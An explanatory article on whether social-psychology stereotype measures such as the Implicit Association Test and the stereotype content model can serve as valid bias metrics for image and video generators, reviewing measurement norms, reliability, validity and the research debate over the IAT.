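# Stereotype Measures from Social Psychology as Bias Metrics for Image and Video Generators

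## What would make a stereotype measure a valid bias metric?

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are AI models that make pictures or short video clips from a written description, called a prompt. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked three popular image generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) for a "color portrait photograph of a competent person" and received images of 147 men and 45 women. Someone evaluating a generator, or choosing between two, will want a number that summarizes this result.

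Counting is the simplest measure, and it works for portraits when two coders can agree about each face. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *T2IAT* that counting fails when a picture shows no recognisable person, or several people from different groups, so they turned to the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In this test, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when "women" shares a response key with "family" than with "career", psychologists infer a stronger association between women and family. The test appeals to evaluators because it gives a single number for how strongly a group is associated with an attribute, and the attribute can be almost anything, including pleasantness.

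Evaluators have also used the stereotype content model (SCM), a theory that stereotypes of social groups differ mainly in warmth (roughly, whether a group seems to mean well) and competence (whether it seems able to carry out its intentions). The SCM gives evaluators expectations to compare with a generator's pictures. Survey respondents tend to rate women as warmer than men and men as more competent than women, and they often see disabled people as warm but not competent.

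With either tool, we need to check whether repeating the measurement gives the same score and whether the score measures what its users think it measures.

### From prompt to number

Developers train generators on millions or billions of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture. An evaluator can learn very little from one picture, so evaluators usually generate a sample of pictures for one prompt and describe the sample.

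Prompts also leave most of the picture open. "Portrait of a person" specifies no gender, age or skin colour, yet a photographic portrait has to show something. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) argue that stereotypes enter here, because the model fills the gap with regularities it learned in training. Newer generators still do this. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for everyday scenes that left out the attribute under study, such as race or gender. When the prompt described a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four generators in the study drew a white couple. Across the benchmark, all four, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, averaged above 3 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5. However, Dai and colleagues had kept only the 1,831 scenes out of 4,705 in which one generator, Qwen-Image, already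 leaned towards the stereotype. The averages are therefore good evidence that stereotyped defaults persist in 2026, but not of how common they are.

Researchers compare pictures without counting people by using an encoder, a model that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They usually use CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore compare a picture with another picture or with a phrase.

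The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take embeddings of two numbers, where CLIP's have several hundred. Suppose a portrait of "a competent person" has the embedding x = (3, 4), a portrait of a man has a = (4, 3) and a portrait of a woman has b = (0, 5). Each has length 5. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the lengths:

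cos(x, a) = (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cos(x, b) = (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 20/25 = 0.80

The competent person is closer to the man by 0.16. This difference is the simplest association score, but real scores average over many pictures on each side.

Several designs use the same arithmetic. Wang and colleagues compare pictures with other pictures. They generate "a child studying astronomy", then the same scene with male and with female words in place of "child", and compute which of these two sets the original pictures resemble more. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) compares pictures with phrases built on words such as "friendly" and "cold". For video, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) encodes 20 frames from each five-second clip and averages them into one embedding.

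An embedding reflects the whole picture, so two portraits can score as similar because they share a backdrop. Sun and colleagues asked for faces on a grey background to limit this sort of problem, and they say that averaging the frames works because their clips are simple and contain little movement. Lichtenberg and colleagues crop each image to the person for part of their analysis. These precautions reduce the problem, but clothing, lighting and expression still affect the score.

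### Who appears and how they look

A stereotype is a shared belief that members of a social group tend to have certain traits or roles. Some stereotypes exaggerate a real difference. Lichtenberg and colleagues adopt one account of how this happens, in which people recall the features that most distinguish a group from others and then treat those features as typical. For example, wheelchairs visually distinguish some disabled people, and they dominate generated pictures of "a disabled person", although many disabled people do not use one. An evaluator who calls a generator's pictures stereotyped is claiming that they follow a pattern that matches what people believe, which does not require the generator itself to have beliefs.

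That pattern can be a representational bias, in who appears (as with the 147 men and 45 women), or a presentational bias, in how members of a group look when they appear. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), an audit of 15,300 DALL-E 2 images covering 153 occupations, examined both.

A generator can be biased in how many men and women it shows without being biased in how it portrays them, and vice versa. Weinmann and colleagues also asked generators for "a man" and "a woman" in equal numbers. On average, the women's faces still filled less of the frame and their heads tilted more. Among smiling faces, the women's smiles were stronger. These differences, which a metric that only counts people would miss, varied by generator. Stable Diffusion gave men's and women's faces the same prominence, and Midjourney produced two smiles in 256 portraits.

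### Three norms for bias

Bias is a deviation from a reference point, so even a perfect count does not measure bias without one. Evaluators use three different reference points, often without defending their choice.

The first norm is that every group should appear equally often. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) applies it with a score from 0 to 1 that measures how far the groups' shares in the images are from a uniform distribution. The second norm is that groups' shares should match those in the population or in an occupation. *BiasIG* (2026) scores generators this way, again using the cosine, here between the generated and real proportions. The third norm takes the generator's own output for a neutral prompt as the standard and compares it with the output when a trait or group is added to the prompt. Lichtenberg and colleagues divide how often each type of person appears under a disability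 prompt by how often that type appears under a matching prompt that does not mention a disability. Older white women, for instance, appeared almost 20 times as often when the prompt specified a mobility impairment.

The same result can pass under one norm and fail under another. In the study by Weinmann and colleagues, 42% of the competent people Midjourney depicted were women, which does not differ significantly from half. An evaluator whose norm is equal shares would report no bias, although this is weak evidence of balance because the margin of error with 64 pictures is about 12 percentage points either way. For the plain prompt "person", however, Midjourney produced 84% women. The word "competent" therefore halved the share of women, and an evaluator whose norm is the model's own baseline would report bias.

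The choice of benchmark can also change the direction of the measured bias. Suppose that 30% of a generator's pictures of chief executives show women, as do 20% of its pictures of "a person", and that 10% of real chief executives are women. The generator under-represents women by 20 points compared with an equal split, but over-represents them by 20 points compared with real chief executives and by 10 points compared with its own pictures of "a person".

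Population shares are also hard to apply to traits such as competence, because no census records who is competent. An evaluator can use shares of the whole population instead, which for gender are close to equal. Weinmann and colleagues in effect do this, since they define representational bias against real-world prevalence but test it against 50/50. Even where a real distribution exists, the data may be thin. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) describes a tool that accepts either a uniform or a real-world reference, but its "real-world" distribution for computer programmers comes from 48 pictures on Google Images, where search results have their own biases.

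User preferences are one possible standard for judging generated images. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 people in the United States what gender mix they found appropriate in pictures of one of six categories of people, including nurses and terrorists. About 26% chose exactly the proportion they believed to be real, 5% chose parity where they believed reality to be unequal, and 14% wanted everyone in the picture to be of the majority gender. On average, people's choices were close to the proportions they believed to be real, though somewhat more balanced for chief executives and nurses. The study covers only gender, and Richter and colleagues note that a preference does not show what is ethically right.

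The generator's own baseline seems the best fit for a measure of stereotypes. A stereotype links a group with a trait, and the baseline separates the effect of the trait word from a general lean towards one group. But a generator that draws only men for "a person" cannot draw more men for "a competent person", so it would score as unbiased.

### Four levels between a concept and a score

The norm is one of several choices an evaluator makes before calculating any numbers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from political science that separates these choices. The table applies the framework to the claim that a generator "holds gender stereotypes", with DALL·E 3's figures from Weinmann and colleagues at the bottom.

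| Level | What it is | For "the generator holds gender stereotypes" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the phrase | Who appears, in which roles, with what pose, clothing and expression |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition that refers to observable things | Adding "competent" to a portrait prompt raises the share of people who look like men |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces the number | Two prompts, 64 pictures for each, human coders, subtraction of one share from the other |
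| Measurements | The numbers themselves | 72% men with the word, 52% without it: a difference of 20 points |

Four processes link the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, and application produces the measurements. The last process, interrogation, is a review of the whole chain for evidence that the measurements are valid.

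The framework is useful mainly when two scores disagree. Another evaluator might define the same background concept as "pictures of competent people resemble pictures of men more than pictures of women", and measure it with CLIP. If the two scores conflict, one instrument may be faulty, or the two definitions may describe different things. Better software can fix a faulty instrument. A difference in definitions is a disagreement about what "gender stereotypes" should mean, and people with no technical training, including members of the groups concerned, can take part in it.

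Work on generators has often skipped the second level. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of their argument, Wallach, Desai and colleagues criticise two older text benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a loose idea of stereotyping to a test. They extend the criticism to studies of text-to-image generation. Dai and colleagues took their scenes from the same two benchmarks. They asked twelve raters whether the associations in 100 of the scenes were real stereotypes, and 76% of the answers were yes. That supports most of the items, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of stereotyping.

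### Reliability

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a simple model in which each measurement equals a true value plus an error. Averaging many measurements cancels out random errors, but not errors that all lean in the same direction. Reliability mostly concerns random error, and validity covers the rest.

A score is reliable if it stays the same when the measurement is repeated and only irrelevant conditions change. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching skill rarely changes that fast. The equivalent test for a generator is to run the same prompts with new seeds. When Dai and colleagues did this for 300 of the scenes they had selected for a stereotyped lean, 61% leaned that way again, compared with 9% of 300 scenes they had rejected. The lean was therefore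 real overall, but judging any single scene from three pictures was unreliable.

Coders are another source of error. Fraser and colleagues had three people code each portrait and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour, partly because of the lighting in the pictures. Even high agreement would not establish validity, because coders can make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes this point about language models that code text.

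It matters whether a flawed measure lacks reliability or validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that an unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea that needs a better implementation, while a reliable measure of the wrong thing may be useful elsewhere.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of a score. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. They divide the evidence into several kinds, as do the later Wallach papers, and a bias score could fail on any of them.

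**Face validity** means that the scores look plausible. An evaluator can sort a few hundred portraits by their "warmth" score and look at the highest and lowest scorers. If the top portraits are merely the brighter ones, something is wrong with the measure. The check is subjective, and passing it is only weak evidence that the measure is valid.

**Content validity** means the instrument covers the concept it claims to cover, and nothing else. One test is whether the attribute is visible in the images. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image explicitly for each side of a stereotype and had AI judges identify the result. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, both requests succeeded in at most 12% of cases. A low bias score on those attributes could mean either that the generator avoids the stereotype or that the attribute can't be seen in its images.

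**Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct, which is what the score is meant to capture. For example, a CLIP-based gender score should rank occupations much as human coders do when they count men and women in the same pictures. The comparison measure also needs evidence that it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two crime-risk scores may agree because both treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, two bias scores that use the same encoder may agree because they share its errors.

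**Discriminant validity** requires a measure to be distinct from measures of other constructs. A competence score that rises whenever someone puts on a suit may be measuring formal dress. If warmth and competence scores rise and fall together across all pictures, the instrument probably measures one general impression of niceness rather than two dimensions.

**Hypothesis validity** is the extent to which scores agree with what is already known about the construct. Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both test whether flowers score as more pleasant than insects, which hardly anyone disputes. Failing this test would cast serious doubt on the measure. Passing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because flowers and insects differ in colour and shape far more than portraits of two people do.

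A measure has **predictive validity** if it predicts an outcome outside the test. An experimenter could show people pictures from a high-scoring and a low-scoring generator, then ask them to choose candidates for a job. If their choices did not differ between the two sets of pictures, the score would have failed to predict harm in hiring. Weinmann and colleagues measured only the pictures. They assume that skewed pictures affect viewers' beliefs, and other research gives some reason to expect this.

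**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people use the score. Sun and colleagues added a debiasing instruction to prompts for OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the results all shifted towards women and Black people. The generator already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, and the instruction strengthened that association. A developer who judged the instruction by its average effect could make those stereotypes worse while the metric improved.

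Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument supported by good evidence in one setting needs to be checked again in the next, and they caution against naively applying tests designed for people to generative AI. The IAT depends on people's response times, which the versions for generators replace with similarity between embeddings. Research on the SCM draws largely on what people say about groups, whereas a generator produces only pictures. Results from human research therefore cannot validate the new scores, though evaluators would have little reason to copy the design of a tool that worked badly on people.

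## How well does the Implicit Association Test work on people?

By the 1980s, white Americans expressed much less hostility towards Black Americans in surveys than they once had, yet wide racial gaps remained in housing, employment, health care and policing. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, describe this mismatch as the puzzle that started research on implicit bias. Perhaps people had attitudes they would not or could not report. To find out, psychologists needed a measure that did not depend on asking people about their attitudes. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) proposed the IAT for this purpose in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*.

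Millions of people have taken the Implicit Association Test. Average scores for large groups are stable, but any one person's score is noisy. The test predicts behaviour only weakly, and psychologists still disagree about what it measures.

### The task, block by block

The original test has five steps. In the first step of the race version, participants sort names, pressing one key for recognisably Black names and another for recognisably white names. In the second, they use the same two keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. In the third, names and words alternate, so each key stands for two categories. The fourth step swaps the keys for the names, and the fifth mixes names and words again, with the new keys for the names.

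Most researchers now split each mixed step into a short practice block and a longer test block, which makes seven blocks. A typical race IAT with faces in place of names looks like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words |
| 4 | 40 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words |
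| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words |
| 7 | 40 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words |

Someone who associates white people with good things should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, and so respond faster in them. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order affects speed. To measure a stereotype instead of an attitude, researchers replace good and bad with attributes such as career and family.

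Greenwald and colleagues first had 32 students sort flowers and insects, and the test detected the expected preference for flowers. The test became famous for their third experiment, in which it detected a preference for white over Black names among white participants who described themselves as unprejudiced.

The score only compares two groups, so a person who is faster when "white" and "good" share a key may like white people more than average, dislike Black people, or both. The editorial *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* lists several things besides associations that affect sorting speed, including items that fit more than one category and the time lost switching between two sorting rules. People can also fake a result by slowing down, speeding up or making deliberate errors.

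### From response times to a score

The 1998 scoring rules dropped the first two trials of each block, counted any response time under 300 milliseconds as 300 and any over 3,000 as 3,000, and took logarithms before averaging. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) compared alternatives using data from a public website where visitors had completed about 1.2 million tests by May 2002. Its preferred score, D, is the difference between a person's mean response times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times.

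Suppose a participant takes 500, 700, 700 and 900 milliseconds to respond when "white" and "good" share a key, and 600, 800, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds when "Black" and "good" share a key. The means are 700 and 800 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of all eight times is about 160.

D = (800 − 700) / 160 ≈ 0.62

The positive score indicates a relative preference for white people. The real calculation uses both the practice and test trials and adds a time penalty for errors.

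D divides by the standard deviation because slow responders tend to show larger raw differences whatever their associations. If a second participant took exactly twice as long on every trial, the raw difference would double to 200 milliseconds, but the standard deviation would also double, so D would still be 0.62.

When Greenwald and colleagues chose the new score, they mainly wanted it to be unrelated to a person's overall speed and to correlate strongly with self-reported attitudes. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Under the old scoring, the correlation with self-report was .11 for attitudes to age, .20 for the stereotype linking men with science, .29 for race and .69 for the candidates in the 2000 presidential election.

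The second criterion, correlation with self-report, is odd for a test meant to reveal what people do not report. Greenwald and colleagues defended it by comparing the IAT to a ruler. A more precise ruler raises the correlation between height and weight, even though the two are different things. Similarly, a better IAT should correlate more strongly with self-report if association strength contributes to both. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes a large overlap between the two kinds of measure, and critics later used that overlap against the test.

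### Consistent within a session, unstable between sessions

The editorial gives meta-analytic averages of .80 for the test's internal consistency (agreement between different parts of one sitting) and .50 for its test-retest reliability (agreement between one person's scores on two occasions). Test-retest reliability varies by topic and reaches about .70 for political attitudes.

A retest correlation of .50 is too low for judging an individual. Averaging repeated tests raises reliability, and *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* reports a reliability of .89 for this method. By the standard formula for combining tests, going from .50 to .89 takes about eight tests. Repeating the test also gives people practice at faking and more chances to drop out.

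A low retest correlation can mean that the test is noisy or that the attitude itself changes. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that noise is the cause, using data on more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT three times over six years. Scores correlated at .40 over the whole period and at .37 and .40 over the two shorter gaps. If attitudes had drifted, the correlation should have been lowest over the whole period, so these results are what one would expect from a stable trait measured with a lot of error.

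Elder et al. (2023) analyzed six datasets covering 2,036 people who had each completed the race IAT twice. They used models that separate several mental processes based on correct and incorrect responses, including the activation of associations and the ability to work out the correct key. That ability was fairly stable between sessions, but the associations were not, although the models could measure them modestly well within a session. Elder et al. conclude that associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure. A person whose IAT performance is consistent over time may therefore just be consistently good at sorting.

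Averages over many people are much more stable, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose that individual scores have a variance of 1, and that differences between university campuses account for only 0.02 of it. If researchers test 200 students per campus, the remaining variance in each campus average is 0.98/200, or about 0.005. The expected correlation between campus averages from two separate samples is then

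0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.80

So campuses can have a very stable ranking even when knowing someone's campus says almost nothing about their score.

### The bias of crowds

Real data show the same contrast. In a study across 18 campuses, the retest correlation was .25 for individuals and .72 for campus averages. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) use this result in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* to defend their 2017 proposal that the IAT mostly picks up associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind at the time. For example, students who walk past a Confederate monument on the way to class might score slightly higher whenever researchers test them. In their account, individual scores fluctuate, but averages for places are stable because the surroundings persist.

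The "bias of crowds" account also addresses the weak link between IAT scores and behaviour. Individual scores predict little, but regional averages correlate with racial disparities in health, school discipline and police use of force. In earlier work, Payne and colleagues found higher average bias in counties where enslaved people had made up a larger share of the population in 1860.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that ordinary measurement error explains all of this. If individuals differ in bias, and more biased people cluster in some places, then averaging will produce stable and predictive group scores even if situations play no special role. They used days of the week to illustrate that a stable group average need not mean bias is a property of the group. Average IAT scores were slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays, and the weekday averages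 had a retest correlation of .95. Yet the weekday explained only about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, while a person's own previous score explained 6%.

Payne and colleagues accept the statistics. They say they claimed only that variation between situations is more systematic than variation between people, not that it is larger. They add that if discrimination were more common on Sundays, that would be worth knowing.

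By this stage the two sides agree on nearly everything except what to call the construct. It is more useful to ask whether a given average is valid. A stable average can still be invalid, because averaging does not remove systematic error. The same applies to an average over thousands of generated pictures. Regional averages also depend on who takes the test, and the 2003 scoring paper warned that its website visitors did not represent any definable population. Some regional predictions also fail. Primbs et al. (2024) expected places with more Ku Klux Klan activity in the 1920s to show more racial bias today. These places did have more white supremacist activity, but they showed less bias on both implicit and self-report measures.

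### Do scores predict behaviour?

The first large meta-analysis was favourable. In a later part of *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological responses, so they accounted for about 7.5% of the variance (the correlation squared). Self-report had a higher average correlation, .361, in the samples that included it (13,068 people). But in 32 samples about behaviour between Black and white people, the kind of case for which psychologists most wanted the IAT, it predicted better than self-report.

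Later estimates were lower, as Fuller (2021) describes in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) looked only at behaviour towards racial and ethnic groups and found an average correlation of .14 between IAT scores and behaviour. The IAT added nothing to what self-report predicted. Carlsson and Agerström (2016) reanalysed the same studies, counting only clearly discriminatory outcomes, and got .15. Forscher and colleagues (2019) reported a correlation of .09 for implicit measures in general, which is less than 1% of the variance.

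Subject matter explains part of the gap, since the 2009 analysis included topics such as voting and consumer choice. But the 2009 figure for racial behaviour alone was still .24, so subject matter cannot explain most of the gap. A larger part comes from which results each analysis counted. Suppose a study records how far people sit from a Black partner, how often they smile and whom they would hire, and the researchers expect the IAT to predict only the seating distance. If the three correlations were .30, .05 and .01, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues would have counted only the .30, while Oswald and colleagues would have counted all three, with an average of .12.

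There is a case for counting every outcome, and also for counting only those where researchers expected a relationship. Some studies include an outcome because the researchers expect no relationship, and counting it unfairly lowers the average. But researchers may decide what they "expected" after seeing the results. Fuller considers both policies justifiable, and even Greenwald and colleagues said so in a 2015 reply. The broader policy seems safer for estimating how well the test would predict a new outcome, because it does not rely on researchers having reported their expectations honestly.

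Small studies are a further problem. Schimmack points to one with 12 participants, in which race IAT scores correlated at .58 with differences in brain activity. He estimates that only about 20% of the variance in race IAT scores is valid. Correcting for this would give a true correlation of 0.58/√0.20, or 1.30, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. Others dispute his 20% estimate, but a correlation from 12 people is unreliable whatever the correct percentage is.

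A meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues (2019) again examined intergroup behaviour and, like the 2009 analysis, took account of what the original researchers had predicted. Defenders of the IAT cite it as evidence that the test predicts something self-report does not. According to Schimmack, it implies that a perfectly reliable IAT would explain about 2% of the variance beyond self-report, and real IATs would explain less.

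Whether a correlation of about .14 is small depends on its use. Fuller notes that taking ibuprofen correlates with headache relief at about the same level, and argues that effects of this size can matter when they recur across many decisions and many people. Tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at .28 to .38. A correlation of .14 could reflect harm across a society, but an employer could not use it to predict which manager will discriminate.

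These correlations do not show that implicit associations cause behaviour. One way to test this is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too. Forscher and colleagues pooled studies that tried this. According to the editorial, the changes in scores were often small, below 0.3 standard deviations, and did not necessarily lead to changes in behaviour. Other research found that the effects of even successful interventions wore off within a couple of days. A lower score after training is therefore weak evidence that someone will discriminate less.

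### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, on the IAT and similar tests. Its 13 authors included people from several sides of the dispute. Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock had worked on the 2013 meta-analysis, Eric Uhlmann had worked on the 2009 one, and Jordan Axt had contributed to both of the 2019 meta-analyses. Paul Connor had criticized the bias of crowds model.

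They tested 2,114 white Americans with four indirect measures, so called because none of them asks for an opinion:

- the standard race IAT;
- a single-category IAT, which shows only Black faces;
- an evaluative priming task, which times how fast people classify words as good or bad just after seeing a face;
- the affect misattribution procedure, in which people rate an unfamiliar symbol after seeing a face, on the theory that their reaction to the face colours the rating.

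Participants also answered direct questions about their racial attitudes and completed four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. In one task, they decided whether to trust a partner with money.

Single tasks are noisy, so the team used structural equation models, which estimate what several tasks have in common (a factor) and separate it from the error specific to each task. The team also repeated the analysis under many combinations of defensible choices to check that the result did not depend on any one of them.

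The indirect measures predicted discrimination, explaining about 2.5% of the variance beyond the roughly 45% that self-report explained. They predicted it somewhat better among people with weaker executive function (roughly, control over attention and impulses) and among people less motivated to control prejudice. This gives limited support to the theory that automatic associations matter most when people cannot or do not try to override them.

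The 2.5% and the 45% both describe factors, with measurement error removed. Actual scores contain that error, and race IAT scores correlated with the four tasks at only .03, .14, .05 and .11. The discrimination tasks' weak internal reliability also lowers these correlations, and the tasks were done in a laboratory with little at stake. Axt and colleagues say the results can be read optimistically or pessimistically, and agree that the next step is to study organisations where people are accountable for their decisions.

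This is the best evidence so far, because the sample was large and people who expected different answers had agreed on the method. It suggests that indirect measures make a small contribution, but gives little reason to prefer them when self-report is available.

### Schimmack's objections to the model

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Mississauga, responded to a 2025 version of the study in two posts on the blog Replication Index, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* and *Willful Incompetence*. He accepts that the predictive effect is real but small, and disputes the claim that the indirect measures capture something distinct from self-report.

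In the published model, the implicit and explicit factors correlated at .41, which suggests that they are related but distinct. Schimmack objects to how the model defines the implicit factor. That factor explains less than 1% of the variance in the priming task (a loading of .08) and about 6% in the misattribution procedure (a loading of .25), so it consists mainly of what the two IATs have in common.

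The two IATs might agree because both measure racial bias well, or because they are almost the same task. Schimmack compares them to two thermometers in direct sunlight, which are both wrong but agree with each other more than with a thermometer in the shade. The published model allowed two of the self-report scales to correlate for reasons other than the attitude itself, but did not allow this for the two IATs.

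He tests his explanation with the discrimination tasks. If the IATs measured bias better than the misattribution procedure, they should also predict discrimination better, but they don't. The misattribution procedure's correlations with the four tasks were .06, .19, .04 and .12, slightly higher on average than the race IAT's.

When Schimmack assumed that the IAT and the misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation between the implicit and explicit factors rose from .41 to about .74. He also fitted a model with a single factor behind all 12 measures. Its comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, was a poor .914 at first but rose to .994 after he let three pairs of similar measures share extra variance.

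The point about the two IATs is convincing because near-identical procedures nearly always share some error. Schimmack's alternative numbers are less certain. He chose the three extra links by looking at where the single-factor model failed in the same data, which makes a good fit easier to achieve, and he also assumed equal validity. The 95% interval around .74 runs from .56 to .92, so even in his model the two factors overlap heavily, though they are not identical.

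He also complains that the team lacked a critic trained in psychometrics (psychological measurement). The team did include sceptics, since Mitchell and Tetlock had criticised the IAT for years, but his objection is about modelling, and it affects what the study can say about distinctness. The 2.5% is also less informative about *implicit* bias if people can self-report much of the implicit factor.

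### What "implicit" means

The 1998 paper defined implicit attitudes as evaluations that influence people's actions or judgements without their awareness. In a 2013 book, Banaji and Greenwald went further and presented the IAT as a way to reveal a part of the mind that cannot be studied by asking people questions. More recently, Greenwald and colleagues have described it as a measure of how strongly people associate concepts, without making any claim about awareness.

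Researchers had reasons to retreat from the claim that the IAT measures unconscious bias. In experiments by Hahn and colleagues (2014) and by Morris and Kurdi (2022), people predicted their own IAT results quite well, and in the later study they did so far better than outside observers. People can also fake their results, so their responses are not wholly beyond their control. Morris and Kurdi suggest a more modest description, "unintentionally revealed associations".

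Predicting a score does not prove direct access to the association, however, because a person who knows that they prefer one candidate can infer how the test will turn out. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, offer people's wrong predictions as evidence that some of the content of implicit evaluations is unconscious. Researchers therefore still defend the claim about awareness, but in a narrower form than in 1998.

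For years, the main argument that the IAT measures something separate was its weak correlation with self-report, which averaged .24 in a 2005 meta-analysis. But two noisy measures of the same thing also correlate weakly. If the IAT has a reliability of .50 and a questionnaire .80, a correlation of .24 implies a true correlation of

0.24 / √(0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 0.38

Accounting for random error alone therefore does not show that the two constructs are the same. To argue that their correlation is close to 1, a critic would also have to show that IATs contain a lot of systematic error, such as people's general tendency to slow down when switching rules.

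Schimmack argues that the evidence does not show that the IAT measures an implicit attitude separate from the one people report. If the IAT and the priming task both measured such an attitude, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-ratings. In data on race, the IAT correlated .24 with priming and .31 with self-ratings. For self-esteem, the IAT and priming were almost unrelated, at .02. These results show poor convergent validity and no sign of discriminant validity.

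Vianello and Bar-Anan analysed the same data as Schimmack but reached a different conclusion. In their model, implicit racial attitudes predicted contact with Black people over and above explicit attitudes, with a standardised coefficient of −.12. In Schimmack's model, the coefficient was .09 and not statistically significant. The estimates for past voting differed more, at .66 in their model and .11 in his. Schimmack prefers his model because it is simpler and fits better. He also notes that in their model, one IAT had a negative loading on the factor meant to represent the IAT method, which is hard to interpret. Both models are plausible, and the data are not strong enough to decide the question when the estimates depend this much on the choice of model.

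Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021) defend the test by arguing that many researchers would expect a large overlap with self-report, since a person may hold one attitude and express it both quickly and on reflection. They also say that attitudes arise from the interaction of a person and a situation, in which case unstable scores don't count against the test. Schimmack replies that if the overlap is that large, a questionnaire is cheaper. And if scores depend on the moment, it is hard to justify telling visitors to a website how biased they are.

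The defence works for some research uses. A psychologist comparing groups or studying how quickly associations come to mind can accept a noisy measure that overlaps with self-report. The defence is much weaker for individual feedback, which Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026) still treats as the central unresolved problem. Schimmack puts the correlation between the race IAT and the underlying bias at about .3. If both are normally distributed, a test with that correlation places about 60% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

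## How does an association test become a score for images and video?

The IAT works on people because they sort some pairings faster than others. Response time would not reveal the associations of a generator such as Stable Diffusion, which usually runs the same number of steps whatever the prompt, so evaluators took a substitute from research on text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) presented the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces response time with the cosine between the embeddings of two words. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applied the same formulas to photographs in the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). The Text-to-Image Association Test (T2IAT) by Wang and colleagues and the Video Embedding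 Association Test (VEAT) by Sun and colleagues apply these formulas to generated images and video clips.

| Test | Items compared | Substitute for response time | What the score is meant to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Words | Cosine between word embeddings | The word embeddings and the text behind them |
| iEAT | Existing photographs | Cosine between image embeddings | The image encoder |
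| T2IAT | Generated pictures | Cosine between CLIP embeddings of pictures | The generator |
| VEAT | Generated clips | Cosine between CLIP embeddings averaged over frames | The generator |

The most important change is in the last column. WEAT and iEAT test the embeddings, so a skew in the embeddings is a finding. T2IAT and VEAT use CLIP to measure the generator's output, so a skew in CLIP adds error to the generator's score.

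### The formulas, with a small example

All four tests use two target sets, X and Y, and two attribute sets, A and B. In the standard check, X is flowers, Y is insects, A is pleasant things and B is unpleasant things. The association score of one target item x is its mean cosine with the items in A minus its mean cosine with the items in B:

s(x, A, B) = mean cos(x, a) − mean cos(x, b)

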